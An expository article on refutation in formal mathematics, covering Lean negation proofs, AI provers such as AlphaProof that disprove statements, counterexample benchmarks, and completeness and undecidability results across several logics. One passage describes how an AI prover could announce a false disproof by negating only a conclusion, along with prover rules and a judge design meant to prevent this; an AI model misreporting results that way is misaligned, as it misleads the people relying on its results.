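The Collatz conjecture could fail in two ways. One is a cycle that does not contain 1, which a computer could confirm by following it once around. Negative numbers have such cycles, such as −5, −14, −7, −20, −10 and back to −5. The sequence could also grow without limit from some starting number. Running it for any finite number of steps can't confirm this, because it might come back down later, so somebody would need to prove that it never does.

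Whether a finite calculation can confirm any counterexample also matters for claims that a proof system can't settle. Adamczewski (2026) notes in *OEIS Open* that a conjecture could be independent of Lean's axioms, so that neither it nor its negation has a proof. If Goldbach's conjecture were independent, it would have to be true, because a finite calculation could verify any counterexample and so prove the negation. The same argument does not work for the Collatz conjecture, because a sequence could grow forever without any proof that it does.

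Sometimes a proof refutes a claim without identifying a counterexample. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that at least half of the whole numbers up to any n greater than 1 have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeated factors. C. B. Haselgrove proved this false in 1958 without finding an n for which it fails. The smallest such n, which Minoru Tanaka found in 1980, is 906,150,257, so testing the first 900 million values of n would have found no counterexample.

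### Proving the negation in Lean

Lean needs no separate kind of certificate for a refutation. The user states the negation of the claim as a theorem and uses the counterexample to prove it. The following theorem uses NAND to refute the claim that every commutative operation on `Bool`, Lean's type with the two elements `false` and `true`, is associative:

```
theorem comm_not_assoc :
    ¬ ∀ op : Bool → Bool → Bool,
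        (∀ x y, op x y = op y x) →
        ∀ x y z, op (op x y) z = op x (op y z) := by
  intro h
  have bad := h (fun x y => !(x && y)) (by decide) false false true
  exact absurd bad (by decide)
```

Lean defines ¬A as "A implies False", where False is a proposition with no proof. `h` stands for a supposed proof of the general claim. The next line applies `h` to NAND, and the first `decide` shows that NAND is commutative by checking every pair of inputs. The result, `bad`, is the associative law for the inputs false, false and true, and the last line shows by calculation that it is wrong. The kernel checks the whole term like any other proof.

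The same method works for a counterexample that a computer can't evaluate in full. Li and colleagues use the claim that every continuous function is differentiable as an example. The absolute value function |x| refutes it, but no computer can try every real number, so a Lean user has to prove that |x| is continuous everywhere and has no derivative at 0.

Breitner used `decide` to convert Carlini's tables into Lean theorems. His first attempt generated a separate theorem for each refuted implication and produced 5.8 gigabytes of files. Another participant suggested listing the laws each table satisfies and the laws it violates. If a table satisfies M laws and violates N, Lean has to check M + N facts to refute M × N implications.

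The negation has to include all of the original theorem's assumptions. For example, the theorem "for every natural number n, if n < 0 then n = 5" is true because no natural number is less than 0. But "for every natural number n, if n < 0 then n ≠ 5" is true for the same reason, so an AI that negated only the conclusion could prove it and wrongly announce a disproof. *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) gives the instructions for an AI prover called h1. To avoid this error, the model must put every variable and assumption inside the negation. It must also never switch to a disproof just because the proof seems too hard.

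*Maestro* (2026) describes a system in which a separate AI agent judges claimed refutations. The judge may accept a refutation only if Lean has compiled a proof of the exact negation or a faithful countermodel. It can also show that the proposed counterexample is invalid, or return "inconclusive".

### Refutation in AI provers

AlphaProof, a theorem prover from Google DeepMind, learned to disprove statements as well as prove them. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes how a language model translated about 1 million mathematical problems into some 80 million Lean statements. Many translations were wrong, and some of the resulting statements were false. For each attempt, the training system randomly assigned AlphaProof to prove or disprove the statement. AlphaProof learned from both kinds of success, so even a bad translation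 could be useful for training. The system did not assign a statement again once AlphaProof had disproved it.

AlphaProof switches to a disproof by using a tactic that replaces the goal with its negation. The tactic relies on an axiom that derives any proposition A from "A implies False". This axiom is inconsistent, since taking A to be False gives a proof of False. The developers made the axiom private, ran each finished proof or disproof through the standard version of Lean, and checked that it used only Lean's three usual axioms.

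Refutation was especially useful at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, where several problems required an answer as well as a proof. Problem 1 was to find all real numbers α such that ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ is a multiple of n for every positive integer n, where ⌊x⌋ is x rounded down. The answer is the even integers. The case α = 1, n = 2 refutes the guess "all integers", because 1 + 2 = 3 is not a multiple of 2.

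For each of these problems, a Gemini model generated 500 candidate answers, and AlphaProof spent up to 10 minutes trying to refute each one. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to Problem 1 and 98% of those to Problem 2, but only 7% of those to Problem 6. Problem 6 asked for the smallest number c such that, for every function of a given kind, a certain expression takes at most c different values. The correct answer is 2, so to refute the answer 3, AlphaProof had to prove that 2 is enough for every such function. That proof is a large part of solving the problem, which may explain the low figure. AlphaProof proved the correct answers to all three problems after two to three days of further training on each.

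Allowing disproofs also lets researchers test AI systems on open conjectures without knowing which are true. Adamczewski, of the research organization Epoch AI, gave language models 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, already translated into Lean. A model could submit a proof of either the conjecture or its negation. With a limit of $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 (30%), GPT-5.5 resolved 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%. AlphaProof Nexus, a more elaborate system built around AlphaProof, had earlier resolved 44.

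By contrast, some benchmarks accept only an object with a particular property, and a program checks whether a submitted object has it. If no such object exists, the problem has no acceptable answer. Adamczewski reports that *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, one such benchmark, estimates that this is true of 10–40% of its problems. His own benchmark avoids this, but he did not recheck the Lean translations of its conjectures. He expects that some are wrong and that wrong ones are easier to resolve, so some of the 147 results may not settle the conjecture the mathematician had in mind.

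Li and colleagues trained two small models to find counterexamples. They made practice problems by taking theorems that already had proofs and removing an assumption. For example, (a × b) ÷ b = a holds for natural numbers if b is not 0. Without that assumption, the claim fails in Lean at a = 1 and b = 0, because Lean defines division by 0 to give 0. They produced 575,039 problems this way, though some have no counterexample because the theorem is true even without the assumption.

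One model proposes a counterexample and the other writes a Lean proof that it works. Any valid counterexample must violate the missing assumption, since otherwise the original theorem would apply to it. The researchers therefore gave partial credit for proving this violation. On a validation set, the models solved about 49% of the problems at the first attempt, compared with 43% for models trained without partial credit. They then tried three further sets of problems:

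| Problems | Number | Best other model, first attempt | Trained models, first attempt | Trained models, nine attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From textbooks of counterexamples | 1,058 | 127 | 222 | 302 |
| From an AI prover's reasoning steps | about 3,000 | 144 | 213 | 295 |
| From machine translations into Lean | about 3,000 | 111 | 174 | 313 |

Even with nine attempts, the models solved only 29% of the textbook problems and about 10% of the problems in each of the other sets. The researchers acknowledge that the sets contain inaccuracies, so a perfect score may not be possible. But many of the textbook claims are presumably false, so the models must often miss counterexamples that exist.

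Other systems use refutation to avoid wasting time on false statements. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* reports that a language model proposed 8,445 proof steps for one theorem about adding signed machine numbers. The system runs QuickCheck and Nitpick on the goals such steps produce and discards any goal with a counterexample, because no further steps could prove it. *Generative Logic* (2025) describes a simpler filter that checks arithmetic conjectures against small addition and multiplication tables and removes most of the false ones before the proof search begins.

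Refutation can also expose a bad translation, such as the version of Fermat's theorem that allowed zeros. *FaithformBench* (2026) gives a prover both a translated statement and its negation and classifies the statement as proved, refuted or inconclusive. In *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026), an AI agent tries to refute each important new statement before other agents build on it. It looks for extreme cases, such as a variable equal to 0 where the statement should exclude that value, and where possible writes the counterexample as Lean code. A coordinating agent reruns that code before anyone changes the statement.

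## First-order logic and counterexamples that must be infinite

A computer can search for a derivation of a claim and for a counterexample to it at the same time. In propositional logic, one of the two searches always succeeds, but in first-order logic both can run forever, because some false claims have no finite counterexample.

Propositional logic combines yes-or-no conditions with "and", "or", "not" and "implies". A model assigns true or false to each condition, so a claim with n conditions has only 2ⁿ models, and a program can test them all. For example, "if a implies b, then b implies a" fails when a is false and b is true, while "if a implies b, then not b implies not a" holds in all four models.

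A search for derivations also ends. With n conditions there are only 3ⁿ different clauses of the kind SAT solvers use, because each condition can appear as it is, appear with "not", or be absent. A program that keeps deriving new clauses from the negation of a claim will either reach a contradiction, which proves the claim, or run out of new clauses, which shows the claim is false. Either search may still be too slow to be practical, since 300 conditions have more than 10⁹⁰ assignments.

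### Gödel's completeness theorem

First-order logic adds "for all" and "there exists". Its statements describe the elements of a structure and the relations between them. A statement is valid if it is true in every structure, but a structure can have infinitely many elements, so no program can test every structure.

In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked whether their axioms and rules for first-order logic were enough to derive every valid statement. Kurt Gödel proved in his 1929 dissertation that they were. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kurt Gödel* (2007) gives the theorem in an equivalent form: for every first-order statement, either the statement is true in some structure or its negation can be derived.

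To see how the proof works, take a statement of the form "for every x there is a y such that ψ(x, y)", where ψ contains no further "for all" or "there exists". Gödel considered longer and longer finite parts of it:

- ψ(x₀, x₁)
- ψ(x₀, x₁) and ψ(x₁, x₂)
- ψ(x₀, x₁) and ψ(x₁, x₂) and ψ(x₂, x₃), and so on.

Each part is a problem in propositional logic. If one of them cannot be satisfied, it has a refutation in propositional logic, and Gödel showed how to turn that into a refutation of the whole statement. If every part has a model, these finite models form an infinite tree in which each model branches into the larger ones that extend it. Each model has only finitely many extensions of the next size, so the tree has an infinite path. Joining the models along that path gives a structure in which the whole statement is true.

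A computer can use this to search for a proof. It negates the claim and tests longer and longer parts of the negation, stopping when it finds a part that is impossible to satisfy. A cruder method is to list all possible texts in order of length, run a proof checker on each and stop at the first derivation of the claim. The theorem guarantees that either search will eventually succeed if the claim is valid.

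The completeness theorem is about statements that are true in every structure, so it does not conflict with Gödel's later incompleteness theorem, which is about truths of ordinary arithmetic that a given set of axioms can't prove.

Birkhoff's completeness theorem, mentioned in the first section, is the counterpart for equations. Its proof takes a law and builds a magma whose elements are expressions, where two expressions count as the same element exactly when they can be proved equal from the law. This one magma satisfies the law and is a counterexample to every equation that can't be proved from the law, but it is often infinite.

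### Why no procedure decides every claim

Hilbert and Ackermann also wanted a method that would determine whether any given first-order statement is valid. This is the *Entscheidungsproblem*, German for "decision problem". Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved in 1936 that no such method exists.

Church (1936), in *A Note on the Entscheidungsproblem*, showed that no method can determine which statements are provable in first-order logic. He began with a larger system that adds symbols and axioms for some arithmetic to first-order logic. His earlier work implied that no method can determine which statements are provable in it. Since the system has only finitely many extra axioms, he could join them into one statement, U. A statement Q is provable in the larger system exactly when "U implies Q", with the arithmetic symbols replaced by variables, is provable in pure first-order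 logic. A decision method for first-order logic would therefore also work for the larger system, which is impossible. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers*, reached the same conclusion from his study of what machines can compute.

Together with Gödel's theorem, this means that no procedure can recognize every invalid claim. If one existed, a computer could run it alongside the search for derivations. For each claim, exactly one of the two would stop, which would solve the decision problem.

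Some invalid first-order claims have only infinite counterexamples. A computer can list all finite structures in order of size and test a claim in each. If every invalid claim failed in some finite structure, this search would eventually detect every invalid claim, which Church and Turing showed no algorithm can do.

### A false claim with no finite counterexample

A standard example involves a relation R with two properties:

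- R is irreflexive, meaning that no element is related to itself.
- R is transitive, meaning that if x is related to y and y is related to z, then x is related to z.

An element y is a successor of x if the relation R relates x to y. The claim is that if R is irreflexive and transitive, some element has no successor.

The claim is true in every non-empty finite structure. Suppose a structure has n elements and each has a successor. A path that starts at any element and keeps moving to a successor has n + 1 entries after n moves, so some element appears twice. By transitivity, that element is related to itself, which contradicts irreflexivity. *Trakhtenbrot's Theorem in Coq* (Kirst and Larchey-Wendling, 2021) uses the same argument in a machine-checked proof that a transitive, irreflexive relation on a finite type has no infinite descending chains.

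The natural numbers under "less than" are a counterexample to the claim. No number is less than itself, "less than" is transitive, and every number n is less than n + 1.

A model finder such as Mace4 tries only finite structures, so it would never find this counterexample. A search for a derivation would also fail, because by soundness any derivable claim would be true of the natural numbers, and this one is not.

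Gödel's construction builds this counterexample in stages. The negation of the claim states that R is irreflexive and transitive and every element has a successor. Each finite part of the negation requires only a chain of some fixed length, such as 0 < 1 < 2 < 3. None of these chains is a counterexample, because the last element has no successor, but joining them all gives the natural numbers, where every element has one.

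A person can see the answer immediately and can prove it in Lean from the three facts about "less than" given above. The Church–Turing result rules out a single procedure that works for every claim, but it does not make any particular claim unsolvable.

### Infinite counterexamples in practice

Infinite counterexamples often appear when people verify software. *An Infinite Needle in a Finite Haystack* (Elad, Padon and Shoham, 2023) illustrates this with a machine that echoes values in numbered rounds. In the starting round, it can echo any one value. In a later round, it can only repeat a value from an earlier round. The goal is to prove that all echoed values are the same.

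The natural proof uses the property that any value echoed after the starting round was also echoed in some earlier round, so tracing a value back should lead to the start. But solvers have trouble combining arithmetic with "for all" and "there exists", so the researchers described the rounds only as an ordered collection with a first element. This description also fits an infinite collection in which the starting round comes before …, −3, −2, −1, 0. Suppose every round except the start has echoed the value v₁. Each of these rounds has an earlier one that echoed v₁, so the property holds, but tracing v₁ back never reaches the start. The machine can then echo a different value in the starting round.

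This counterexample arises because the first-order description is missing an assumption. It is not a fault in the machine, since a real machine has only finitely many rounds before any given round. When a user adds the axiom that every echoed value has an earliest round, existing solvers can complete the proof.

Elad and colleagues represent the infinite part of the counterexample by a single node that stands for all integers up to 0, and the rule that the round before x is x − 1. A computer can check such a description by translating the claim into a decidable form of integer arithmetic. Their tool, FEST, found infinite counterexamples in all 21 test problems, while the solvers Z3 and cvc5 and the theorem prover Vampire failed on all of them. *Experiments on Infinite Model Finding in SMT Solving* (2023) reported that leading SMT solvers failed on even very small problems of this kind. But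 FEST can't succeed on every false claim, because some infinite structures have no description in its format.

A search for derivations can also produce an infinite counterexample. Theorem provers such as Vampire and E negate the claim and keep deriving consequences. Sometimes they run out of new consequences without reaching a contradiction, which logicians call saturation. If the prover's method is complete, saturation shows that the claim is false. *Case Study* (Janota, Rawson and Schulz, 2026) explains how to turn the resulting set of consequences into an explicit counterexample when the claim is about equations.

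One of their examples is the claim that law 477 of the Equational Theories Project implies law 1426:

- Law 477: x = y∘(x∘(y∘(y∘y)))
- Law 1426: x = (x∘x)∘(x∘(x∘x))

Here the prover stops immediately, because law 477 and the negation of law 1426 have no new consequences under its rules. The counterexample is built by using law 477 to replace y∘(x∘(y∘(y∘y))) with x wherever it appears. Its elements are all the expressions built from a letter a that this replacement can't shorten. Two elements are combined by writing ∘ between them and simplifying the result. Law 477 holds in this magma because its right side always simplifies to x. Law 1426 fails because a and (a∘a)∘(a∘(a∘a)) can't be simplified, so they are different elements.

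Every counterexample to the claim that law 477 implies law 1426 is infinite. In a magma that satisfies law 477, fix y and let c = y∘(y∘y). Law 477 says that y∘(x∘c) = x, so multiplying by c on the right and then by y on the left returns every element to itself. In a finite magma, the two operations must also cancel in the opposite order, so (y∘x)∘c = x. Setting x = y gives (y∘y)∘(y∘(y∘y)) = y, which is law 1426.

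The counterexample from a saturated prover depends on simplification always ending and giving the same result regardless of the order of the steps. Janota and colleagues used separate tools to prove both properties for 261 of the 304 counterexamples they studied. They checked the tools' certificates with CeTA, a program that relies on a library formalized in Isabelle. They did not yet know how to automate the check for the other 43.

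### Truth in finite structures

Sometimes only finite structures matter, as with the contents of a database. If a claim fails in one of them, a computer that tests finite structures in order of size will eventually find a counterexample. Derivation search loses the similar guarantee it has in ordinary first-order logic, because no such search can prove every claim that is true in all finite structures.

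This follows from a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. Its usual proof starts with a Turing machine M, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. One then writes a first-order statement φ describing a complete run of M, in which M starts correctly, follows its rules at every step and halts at the last moment. The elements of a structure represent moments in time and positions on the tape, and relations record which symbol is in each position at each moment.

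If M halts, its run gives a finite structure in which φ is true. Conversely, any finite structure in which φ is true describes a halting run of M. So "not φ" is true in all finite structures exactly when M never halts.

Suppose that a proof system could derive exactly the statements that are true in all finite structures, and that a computer could check its derivations. One could then run M while searching for a derivation of "not φ". The run would end if M halts, and the search would find a derivation if it doesn't. This would decide for every machine whether it halts, which Turing proved impossible.

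Kirst and Larchey-Wendling checked a proof of the theorem in Rocq. They started from a matching puzzle that is easier to formalize than a Turing machine. Each puzzle is a list of pairs of strings, such as 0/01 and 10/0, and the goal is to determine whether some sequence of pairs, with repeats allowed, spells the same string on both sides. Using these two pairs in order works, since the left sides join to give 010 and so do the right sides. No algorithm solves all such puzzles, and each puzzle has a corresponding first-order statement that is true in some finite structure exactly when the puzzle has a solution. They also proved that a language with a single two-place relation, like R above, is enough for the theorem.

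The successor claim is true in all finite structures, but first-order logic can't derive it. One could add it as an axiom for reasoning about finite structures, but by Trakhtenbrot's theorem, no list of axioms that a computer can check is enough to derive every claim that is true in all finite structures. The same problem occurs with equations. Law 477 implies law 1426 in every finite magma, but no sequence of substitutions and replacements derives law 1426 from law 477.

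The theorem also limits what we can conclude from a failed search. No computable formula gives, for every claim, a size within which a finite counterexample must appear if one exists. With such a formula, a computer could search up to that size and decide whether the claim is true in all finite structures, which the theorem rules out.

More restricted logics do have such limits. Suppose a claim uses only k yes-or-no properties of single elements, with no relations between elements and no equality. The elements then fall into at most 2ᵏ kinds, and keeping only one element of each kind doesn't change whether the claim is true. If the claim is false, it therefore has a counterexample with at most 2ᵏ elements, or eight for three properties. A logic has the finite model property if every refutable claim has a finite counterexample. If it also has a complete proof system with checkable derivations,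 searching for a proof and a finite counterexample at the same time will settle every claim.

Even without such a guarantee, finite search often works. *Finite Model Finding for Parameterized Verification* (2010) reports that Mace4 took 0.03 seconds to find a finite model that proved the safety of a protocol that prevents two processes from using the same resource at once. The paper acknowledges that the only suitable models might have been infinite, but reports that finite ones were enough for many known problems of this type.

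### Running both searches side by side

*Coinductive Techniques for Checking Satisfiability of Generalized Nested Conditions* (2024) describes a procedure that looks for a contradiction and builds a model at the same time. It stops with a contradiction if there is no model, stops with a model if there is a finite one, and runs forever if all the models are infinite. Applying it to the negation of a claim gives the three cases in the table below, which assumes unlimited time and memory. The table uses "may run forever" because saturation can end a derivation search without a proof.

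| Claim | Example | Search for a derivation | Search through finite structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | An operation that gives the same result for every pair of inputs is commutative | Stops with a derivation | Runs forever |
| False in some finite structure | Every commutative operation is associative | Finds no derivation and may run forever | Stops with a counterexample |
| False only in infinite structures | If a relation is irreflexive and transitive, some element has no successor | Finds no derivation and may run forever | Runs forever |

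## Other logics, where completeness can fail

In first-order logic, every claim has either a derivation or a counterexample, even if a computer can't find it. This depends on allowing any structure that satisfies the assumptions to serve as a counterexample, including strange ones. But people often have particular structures in mind, as when a number theorist asks what is true of the natural numbers or an engineer asks what happens over a sequence of steps. Excluding all other structures can remove a claim's only counterexamples without providing a derivation, so the claim may have neither.

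### Goodstein's theorem

In 1944 Reuben Goodstein proved a theorem about sequences that seem to grow forever. Each sequence starts with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written the same way, such as 35 = 2^(2^2 + 1) + 2 + 1. Replacing every 2 with 3 and subtracting 1 gives the next term. Writing that term in powers of 3, replacing every 3 with 4, and subtracting 1 gives the term after that, and the process continues with larger bases.

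The Goodstein sequence starting from 3 is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it begins 4, 26, 41, 60, 83 and keeps growing, but it eventually reaches 0 after a number of steps that has more than 121 million digits. Goodstein's theorem states that every such sequence reaches 0.

The proof uses ordinals, which extend the counting numbers past infinity. Replacing the base with ω, the first infinite ordinal, gives an ordinal for each term:

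| Base | Value | Value written in that base | Ordinal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2^2 | ω^ω |
| 3 | 26 | 2·3^2 + 2·3 + 2 | ω^2·2 + ω·2 + 2 |
| 4 | 41 | 2·4^2 + 2·4 + 1 | ω^2·2 + ω·2 + 1 |
| 5 | 60 | 2·5^2 + 2·5 | ω^2·2 + ω·2 |
| 6 | 83 | 2·6^2 + 6 + 5 | ω^2·2 + ω + 5 |

Changing the base leaves the ordinal the same, and subtracting 1 makes it smaller. Ordinals can't keep decreasing forever, so the sequence must reach 0.

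Peano arithmetic is the standard first-order theory of the natural numbers. Its axioms describe addition and multiplication and allow induction for any property its language can express. In 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that Goodstein's theorem cannot be proved in Peano arithmetic. A search for a counterexample among the natural numbers also fails, because there isn't one.

By Gödel's completeness theorem, some structure satisfies the Peano axioms but violates Goodstein's theorem. Logicians call it a non-standard model. It contains 0, 1, 2 and so on, plus extra elements larger than all of these.

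First-order logic allows such models because it is compact, meaning that a set of statements has a model if every finite part of it does. We can add a new name, c, to Peano arithmetic, along with the axioms c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on. The ordinary numbers satisfy Peano arithmetic and any finite number of the new axioms if c is large enough, so all the axioms together have a model. In that model, c is larger than every ordinary number.

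For each ordinary starting number, Peano arithmetic can prove that the sequence reaches 0 by following the calculation to its end. The sequence that violates the theorem must therefore start from one of the extra elements. This counterexample shows that the Peano axioms don't settle Goodstein's theorem, but it gives no reason to doubt the theorem for ordinary numbers. A computer couldn't produce the model either, since Stanley Tennenbaum proved in 1959 that no program can compute addition in a countable non-standard model of Peano arithmetic.

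A user who can't prove Goodstein's theorem from the Peano axioms can move to a stronger system, such as standard set theory or Lean, where the proof with ordinals works.

### Gödel's incompleteness theorems

Moving to a stronger system never removes the problem completely. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, applies to any consistent system that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a computer can list. Every such system has no derivation for some true statement about the natural numbers.

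For systems that derive only truths, this follows from the same argument as Trakhtenbrot's theorem. If such a system could derive "machine M never halts" for every machine that never halts, it could be used to solve the halting problem, so there must be at least one such machine for which it can't. Adding "this machine never halts" as an axiom settles that case but leaves other machines for which the system still can't derive it.

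The limit also affects software, because Hoare logic, a system for proving programs correct, relies on facts about arithmetic.

A system is consistent if it can't derive a contradiction. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. Gerhard Gentzen proved in 1936 that Peano arithmetic is consistent, but he used induction on ordinals up to ε₀, which lies beyond ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. By Gödel's theorem, Peano arithmetic can't justify that induction. The general proof of Goodstein's theorem uses ordinals from the same range.

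### Second-order logic

In full semantics, second-order logic can exclude non-standard models because its statements can refer to every set of elements in a structure. The induction axiom requires any set that contains 0, and contains n + 1 whenever it contains n, to contain every element. The set of ordinary numbers meets both conditions, so the structure has no other elements.

This precision makes the logic incomplete. There are finitely many second-order Peano axioms, so one can join them into a single statement P. A statement A is true of the natural numbers exactly when "P implies A" is true in every full model. If a proof system with computer-checkable derivations could derive everything that is true in all full models, a computer could list all the truths of arithmetic, which Gödel's first theorem rules out.

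Under full semantics, a statement's validity can even depend on open questions about sets. The continuum hypothesis says that no set is larger than the set of natural numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. There is a second-order statement that is true in all full models exactly when the continuum hypothesis is true. The standard axioms of set theory, if consistent, can neither prove nor refute the hypothesis.

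### Henkin models

In 1950 Leon Henkin showed how to restore completeness by admitting more models. In a Henkin model, "every set" can mean every set in a smaller collection, as long as the collection includes every set that a formula can define. A non-standard model of arithmetic becomes possible again because the collection may leave out the set of ordinary numbers. With more models, fewer statements are true in all of them, and a proof system can derive every statement that is.

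Higher-order logic is similar but also has functions, functions that take functions as inputs, and so on. *HOL in HOL* (Benzmüller and Kirchner, 2026) gives a machine-checked completeness proof for the core logic behind provers such as Isabelle/HOL and HOL Light. A formula can be derived from some assumptions exactly when it is true in every Henkin model of those assumptions.

They compare two ways of saying that there are infinitely many individuals:

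- An infinite list of statements says that there are at least 1, at least 2, at least 3 individuals, and so on.
- The Dedekind axiom says that some function from individuals to individuals never gives the same output twice and misses at least one individual. On the natural numbers, n → n + 1 is such a function.

In a standard model, where function types contain every function, the list and the axiom are equivalent. But the axiom can't be derived from the list. A derivation is finite, so it can use only finitely many statements from the list, perhaps those up to "at least 10 individuals". A model with ten individuals satisfies those statements but violates the axiom, because a function from a finite set to itself that never repeats an output must output every element.

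By completeness, some Henkin model must satisfy the entire list and violate the axiom. Benzmüller and Kirchner prove that a countable one exists. It has infinitely many individuals, but its collection of functions includes none like n → n + 1. We can describe such a function from outside the model, but in the model "there exists a function" ranges only over the functions in that collection.

A Henkin countermodel therefore proves that a claim has no derivation from the assumptions, but the claim may still be true in every standard model. In that case the user may need another axiom, such as Dedekind's. This problem can't arise with a finite set of individuals, because a formula in this logic can define any function on a finite set by listing its values. So if Nitpick finds a genuine model with five individuals, that model isn't missing any functions.

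### Modal logic

Modal logic adds the symbol □, which usually means "necessarily". Its models consist of worlds, some of which are accessible from others. The formula □p is true at a world if p is true at every world accessible from it. The basic system, K, places no restrictions on which worlds are accessible from which.

A model with three worlds refutes the claim that □p implies □□p. Only world 2 is accessible from world 1, and only world 3 is accessible from world 2. The proposition p is true at world 2 but false at world 3. □p is true at world 1, because p is true at the only world accessible from it. But □p is false at world 2, so □□p is false at world 1.

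If K can't derive a formula with s subformulas, the formula has a countermodel with at most 2^s worlds. We can build one from any countermodel, even an infinite one, by merging worlds that agree on the truth value of every subformula. There are at most 2^s ways to assign true or false to the subformulas, so at most 2^s worlds remain. One merged world can access another if any original world in the first could access any original world in the second.

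The merging preserves the truth value of every subformula. Suppose the subformula □A was true at the original worlds that formed a merged world. Then A was true at every world accessible from them. A has the same truth value at any worlds merged with those, so A is true at every world accessible from the merged world. If □A was false at an original world, then A was false at some world accessible from it, and this still holds after the merging.

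The formula "□p implies □□p" has four subformulas, counting itself, so a computer needs to check only models with at most 16 worlds. If none of these models refutes a formula with four subformulas, that formula is derivable in K. The search always ends, but the bound grows quickly with the number of subformulas, and practical solvers use better methods than trying every model.

Counterexamples can also reveal mistakes in a logic's axioms. *Formalizing a Many-Sorted Hybrid Polyadic Modal Logic in Lean* (2026) formalizes a modal logic that can name individual worlds. While trying to prove the logic sound, the researchers found that a published axiom and two rules lacked necessary restrictions. They built a countermodel to the original axiom in Lean, then corrected the system and completed the soundness proof.

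### Modal logics that miss some truths

Other modal logics add axioms to K. A frame specifies a set of worlds and which worlds see which, but not the truth values of letters such as p. The frames of a logic are those in which its axioms are true at every world, whatever truth values the letters have. In 1974 Kit Fine and S. K. Thomason independently described modal logics that can't derive some formula true in all their frames. For such a formula, a search for a derivation and a search for a counterexample among the logic's frames both fail.

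George Boolos and Giovanni Sambin gave a simpler example in 1985. They added to K the axiom

□(□p ↔ p) → □p.

All the frames of this logic are transitive, meaning that if w sees x and x sees y, then w sees y. Suppose w sees x and x sees y, but w doesn't see y. Make p false at y and at every world that leads to y through a chain of worlds, each seeing the next, and make p true everywhere else. At each world that w sees, p is false exactly when that world sees a world where p is false. So □p and p agree at every world w sees, and the left side of the axiom is true at w. But p is false at x, which w sees, so □p is false at w and the axiom fails.

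Every frame for Boolos and Sambin's logic is transitive, so □p implies □□p in all of them, but the logic cannot derive this implication. Henkin's approach restores completeness by allowing models in which p can stand for only some sets of worlds. These models include a counterexample to "□p implies □□p", but the counterexample depends on the restriction on p.

### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic describes an infinite sequence of steps, using terms such as "next", "always" and "eventually". Engineers use it to state requirements such as "every request eventually gets a reply".

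The logic is decidable, and every false formula has a counterexample that consists of a finite beginning followed by a loop. For example, a two-step loop in which p alternates between true and false refutes the claim that if p is true infinitely often, then p eventually stays true forever. The computer only has to store those two steps to represent the infinite sequence.

Linear temporal logic isn't compact, though. One counterexample is the set containing "eventually p" and, for every n, "not p at step n". Every finite subset has a model, since p can be true at a step the subset doesn't mention. The whole set has no model, because p would have to be true at some step and false at every step. In a non-standard model of arithmetic, p could be true at a step beyond all the ordinary ones, but linear temporal logic doesn't allow such steps.

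Some proof systems can derive every formula that is true in all sequences, but none can derive every consequence of every infinite set of assumptions. For example, if p is false at step 0, step 1, step 2 and so on, it follows that p is never true. A finite derivation can use only finitely many of these assumptions, and they don't rule out p being true at some other step.

### Is Lean consistent?

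Lean's logic is a dependent type theory, in which a type can mention particular values, such as "lists of length n". To avoid paradoxes, Lean arranges its types in universes. The type of natural numbers belongs to one universe, which belongs to the next, and so on. A single derivation uses only finitely many universes.

In his 2019 thesis, Carneiro built a model of Lean's logic in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, extended with inaccessible cardinals. An inaccessible cardinal is an infinite size so large that it can't be reached by taking power sets of smaller sets or by combining fewer than that many smaller sets. The sets built in stages below it satisfy all the axioms of ZFC, so they can serve as one of Lean's universes. As Broekhoff (2025) summarizes in *Don’t trust, verify*, ZFC with n + 1 inaccessible cardinals proves that Lean with n + 1 universes is consistent. Any derivation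 of a contradiction in full Lean would use only finitely many universes, so ZFC with some finite number of inaccessible cardinals would also be inconsistent.

Conversely, Lean can build models of ZFC with any chosen number of inaccessible cardinals. *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* (Carneiro, 2026) shows that much of this strength remains even without Lean's axiom of choice. It proves the consistency of ZF, which is ZFC without choice. The proof assumes only excluded middle, the principle that every statement is true or false, and uses two universes besides the one for propositions.

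The proof represents each set as a tree with one branch for each element. The hard part is Replacement, the axiom that if a rule assigns one object to each element of a set, those objects form a set. Building the tree for this set in Lean requires a function that produces the objects. Without choice, a proof that each object exists and is unique doesn't provide that function, so logicians had reason to expect a much weaker system. Carneiro solves this with recursive functions, because in Lean a proof that a recursion ends can control the computation. The Lean development is about 2,000 lines long, and according to Lean, the final theorem depends on no axioms.

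If ZF could prove that this part of Lean is consistent, it could also prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out unless ZF is inconsistent. A consistency proof for Lean therefore requires assumptions stronger than ZF.

Carneiro's 2019 proof also doesn't apply directly to the current version of Lean. *Lean4Lean* explains that Lean 4 added features that affect the theory, including a new treatment of some recursive types. The thesis also contained an error in its proof that any two types of the same term are definitionally equal, so that claim is now a conjecture. According to *Lean4Lean*, the soundness of the logic doesn't depend on the conjecture, because the model can be constructed without it, but a full proof that the checker is correct needs some form of it.

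### From consistency to truth

A consistent system can still prove false statements. For example, if ZFC is consistent, then the axiom "ZFC is inconsistent" is false, but adding it to ZFC still gives a consistent system.

Bresolin and Mamino, in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, rule out such a mismatch between Lean and set theory for a large class of statements. They show that Lean and ZFC with inaccessible cardinals prove exactly the same sentences of second-order arithmetic, which concerns natural numbers and sets of natural numbers. In their example, if somebody proves the twin prime conjecture in Lean, a proof also exists in set theory, so a mathematician who accepts those set-theoretic axioms has to accept the conjecture.

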